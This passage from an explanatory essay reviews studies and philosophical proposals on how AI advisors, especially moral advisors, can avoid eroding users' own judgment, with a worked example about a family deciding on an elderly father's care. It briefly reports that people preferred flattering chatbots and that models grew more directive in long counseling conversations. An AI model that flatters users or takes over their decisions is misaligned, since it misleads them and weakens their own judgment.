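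A personal chatbot could do something similar by asking its user to decide alone on one moral question in five, chosen at random. Users would then practice on hard questions as well as the ones they find easy. But the chatbot would need to exempt urgent questions, such as one from someone who is afraid of their partner. Users who wanted an answer could also open another chatbot.

### Feedback, warnings and lessons in thinking

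The Turkish students whose chatbot gave only hints avoided the harm seen with the plain version. Designers can also leave the answers available and try to change how people use them. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested two ways of doing this with 704 people in the United Kingdom, who practiced fractions and then took a test without AI.

The first was feedback. After each practice problem, people read a short AI-written account of how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for next. The second was a reward of points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

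| During practice | Asked for the whole answer | Score on the test without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI | 18% of problems | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the four groups with AI, people who received feedback scored about five points higher on the test than people who didn't. This is one of the few results on unaided performance, but the evidence is weak. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect and used a one-sided test. The two-sided interval for the odds of a correct answer runs from 0.98 to 2.33 times the odds without feedback, so it just includes no effect. There was also little harm for feedback to prevent, because people with ordinary AI did not do significantly worse than people with none.

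The feedback seemed to interrupt the habit of asking for whole answers. People who had asked for one whole answer asked for the next one 70 percent of the time without feedback and 56 percent of the time with it. The reward mainly led people to use the assistant less, and their test scores did not improve.

General advice on using AI to learn may not be enough to improve learning. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Franco and colleagues in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a short lesson in Esperanto and then practiced. Some could use ChatGPT, some could use it and also received written guidance on using it to learn, and others could only browse the web. On an exam without AI, neither ChatGPT group differed significantly from the students who could only browse the web. The feedback in the fractions experiment may have worked better because it described what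 each person had just done, though fractions and Esperanto are also very different subjects.

Warnings can help when the AI is biased. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had people classify images of tissue for a fictional disease, first 60 images with help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake, then 25 alone. Without a warning, people tended to carry the AI's bias into their own decisions, an example of mis-skilling. Warning them about AI errors reduced this, and telling them the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80 percent of the time. But even with the warning, people who had used the AI made more mistakes than people who had never used it.

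A more ambitious remedy is to teach people how to reason. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy recommended ways to market the university's merchandise store. The researchers randomly assigned whole class periods to either ChatGPT or an exercise in causal reasoning, to both, or to neither. The exercise, which was unrelated to AI, used a game, examples and questions to teach students how to link causes to effects and explain why a solution might fail.

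Students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher on a five-point scale. The exercise did not raise scores, but students who did it produced a wider range of ideas and gave clearer explanations of when those ideas might fail. Students who used ChatGPT and did the exercise got both benefits. This suggests that people can use AI without losing the benefit of a recent lesson, at least during the same assignment. The study did not test students after taking ChatGPT away, so it can't show whether the exercise protects skill.

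These methods would be easy to adapt to moral advice. A chatbot could tell a user that they had asked it to decide nine of their last twelve dilemmas and had never disagreed with its answer. It could also warn them that it tends to favor following rules. A short lesson could teach people to list everyone a decision affects and to ask what fact would change their mind. But a person in a family crisis may be less receptive than a student doing fractions, and no one knows whether any of this would improve people's moral judgment.

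### Verdicts, flags and questions

Changing the form of an AI advisor's advice can also leave more of the judgment to the user. *Just Following AI Orders* tested this on a morally serious decision, whether to send the police or medical help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, neither clinicians nor members of the public showed bias. When a biased algorithm made recommendations, both groups chose the police more often if the person was an African-American or Muslim man.

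Other participants saw only a flag when the algorithm predicted a risk of violence. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, the flag described the situation without telling people what to do. Like people who received no advice, these participants made unbiased decisions. They had to do more of the weighing themselves, which could also give them more practice, but the experiment did not test their judgment afterward.

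Philosophers have designed moral advisors with similar differences in mind. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) compares several of these designs.

In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an AI advisor that would apply the user's values. The user would choose a moral framework, within limits set by experts, and the advisor would work out what it implies in each situation. It would also watch for biases and other conditions that could distort the user's judgment. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, point out that a company could design such an advisor to favor its own interests. They suggest certifying these advisors and having them give a detailed justification for every recommendation.

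In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic advisor that asks users what they mean by a word, whether they have a better reason and whether two of their claims contradict each other. It can also supply facts, point out biases and suggest how to carry out a decision, but it has no fixed set of values and gives no verdict.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that a moral advisor should inspire people instead of acting as an authority. They compare telling someone it is raining with pointing at the window. A person who looks outside no longer has to trust the speaker. Similarly, an inspiring advisor would draw attention to something and let users see its importance for themselves. This is meant to strengthen both their motivation to do what is right for its own sake and their understanding of why it is right.

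They consider the Socratic advisor the most promising example, but don't limit inspiration to asking questions. An advisor could also inspire by making a claim, even a questionable one, if the user treated it as an idea to examine. The test is whether people think about the output or simply obey it, which depends on the user as well as the design.

### One family, four advisors

Suppose Nadia's father, who is 82 and lives alone, has fallen twice this winter. He wants to stay in his apartment. Nadia could pay for visiting carers, move him in with her and her teenage son, or persuade him to enter a care home. She explains this to an AI moral advisor.

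An advisor that gives verdicts tells Nadia that her father should enter the care home because the next fall could kill him. She has noticed the problem and chosen which facts to mention, and she still has to talk to him, but she can skip weighing the reasons for and against the move. If she forgot to mention that his closest friends live in his building, the advice may not account for them, and she may not notice the omission.

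Nadia has already told Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor that she ranks family duty above her career and comfort. The advisor concludes that her father should move in with her, and warns that she has slept badly and may be judging in a panic. She weighed her values when she ranked them, but only in general terms. She hasn't asked whether family duty means keeping her father safe or respecting his wishes, or what she owes her son.

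The Socratic advisor asks Nadia what she means by "safe," and whether she has evidence that a care home would prevent falls. She says her father should decide for himself, but that she plans to reserve a room before telling him. The advisor asks how that plan fits with letting him decide. Nadia realizes she has been avoiding the conversation with him, and she now has to decide how much risk he is entitled to take.

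An advisor built to inspire might say that the care home is the best choice because it would let Nadia stop worrying. She objects that this is a reason about her, not him, and realizes it has been influencing her. The advisor then suggests she spend a day with him in his apartment. She meets the neighbors who bring him soup and wants to find a way for him to keep seeing them.

| Advisor | Noticing what matters | Weighing it | Acting |
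| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives verdicts | Nadia, when she describes the problem | Mostly the advisor | Nadia |
| Applies her values | Nadia, with warnings about her state of mind | Nadia in advance, then the advisor | Nadia |
| Asks Socratic questions | Nadia, with prompts | Nadia | Nadia, with practical suggestions |
| Inspires | Nadia, after the advisor draws her attention to something | Nadia | Nadia, perhaps with stronger motivation |

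Nadia has to act in every version, so the designs differ mainly in how much she weighs the decision herself. These differences could easily disappear in use, because she could argue with the advisor that gives verdicts, or answer two questions from the Socratic advisor and then demand to know what it would do.

### Friction, steering and missing feedback

Nadia may not want the effort of working through questions while the hospital is waiting for her answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. It also cites research suggesting that people get around restrictions when an unrestricted assistant is available. People also preferred flattering chatbots in earlier experiments, so a company that offered only demanding questions could lose users to one that offered quick reassurance.

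Friction doesn't always put people off, however. In *To Trust or to Think*, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than suggestions shown immediately, but they were about as willing to use them frequently (3.6 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale). They were paid to take part in a 15-minute study, so their ratings are weak evidence of what they would choose at home. Feedback on people's own use of AI may be easier to accept, because it leaves the AI's answers available.

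Questions can also steer people. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai acknowledge that a pointed question can assert a moral view, such as asking someone if they're sure they want the steak instead of the vegan pizza. An advisor that asked Nadia only about falls would push her toward the care home, and one that asked only about her father's friends would push her away from it. She might resist this less than an open recommendation, because she would think she had reached the conclusion herself. Researchers could measure the influence by randomly assigning people different sets of questions about the same dilemma. If the choice of questions changed people's decisions as much as opposing verdicts do, Socratic advice would be less neutral than it looks.

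Practice may also do little good without feedback. The Socratic advisor can tell Nadia that two of her claims conflict, but she could resolve the conflict by abandoning the better one. After years of such conversations, she might have learned to defend her decisions well without making better ones. She would learn more by returning to the decision three months later and asking her father how he was. An advisor could remind her to do this, although a bad outcome wouldn't prove the decision wrong.

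The case for inspiring advisors is philosophical, and Landes, Voinea and Uszkai did not test one on users. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a related creativity experiment in which an AI that asked questions instead of supplying ideas preserved the quality of people's ideas and their sense of ownership, but made the work feel harder. In the self-driving-car discussions, a supportive AI led students to back up more of their claims, but one that challenged them did not. A Socratic advisor may therefore need to be encouraging as well as critical.

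### Measuring whether a chatbot takes over

People choosing between AI advisors need to know how each one behaves in long conversations. *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) describes the Cognitive Atrophy Bench, a test from Canada's Vector Institute. It uses 1,576 real counseling conversations and more than 42,000 replies from five language models. Three clinical experts and seven reviewers in graduate training scored replies on 20 features, such as whether a reply gives directions, makes assumptions about the user or asks open questions. The reviewers highlighted the words that justified each score.

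The models generally responded well to obvious signs of danger. They were less reliable when people wanted help with a decision or a complicated emotional problem, often giving directions and recommendations instead of asking open questions. They also became more directive as conversations went on.

Badawi and Dolatabadi make clear that, despite its name, the benchmark measures the models' replies, not atrophy in users. A directive reply is sometimes right, and human counselors may also move from exploring a problem to planning what to do about it. Comparing the models with the original counselors at the same point in each conversation would show whether the models take over more than a good human advisor does. Researchers would then need to test whether people who talk to more directive models become worse at making decisions on their own.

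### The evidence for each design

The entries below refer to the experiments and proposals already described.

| Design | Tested effect on unaided skill | Evidence in moral matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering first and other cognitive forcing | Not measured | Failed to reduce AI bias in judgments of psychiatric patients |
| Periods without AI | No trial; among doctors who alternated, results fell in Poland but not in Japan | None |
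| Random sample of decisions | Not measured | Proposal only |
| Hints instead of answers | Exam scores about the same as with a textbook | None |
| Feedback on one's own AI use | About five points higher in fractions, but possibly chance | None |
| Written guidance | No improvement in Esperanto | None |
| Warnings about AI errors | Less bias in later unaided decisions | None |
| Exercise in causal reasoning | Not measured after ChatGPT use | None |
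| Flags instead of recommendations | Not measured | Kept decisions about calling the police unbiased |
| Advisor that applies the user's values | Not measured | Philosophical argument |
| Socratic advisor | Not measured in the proposal | Philosophical argument; mixed results from related experiments |
| Advisor that inspires | Not measured in the proposal | Philosophical argument |
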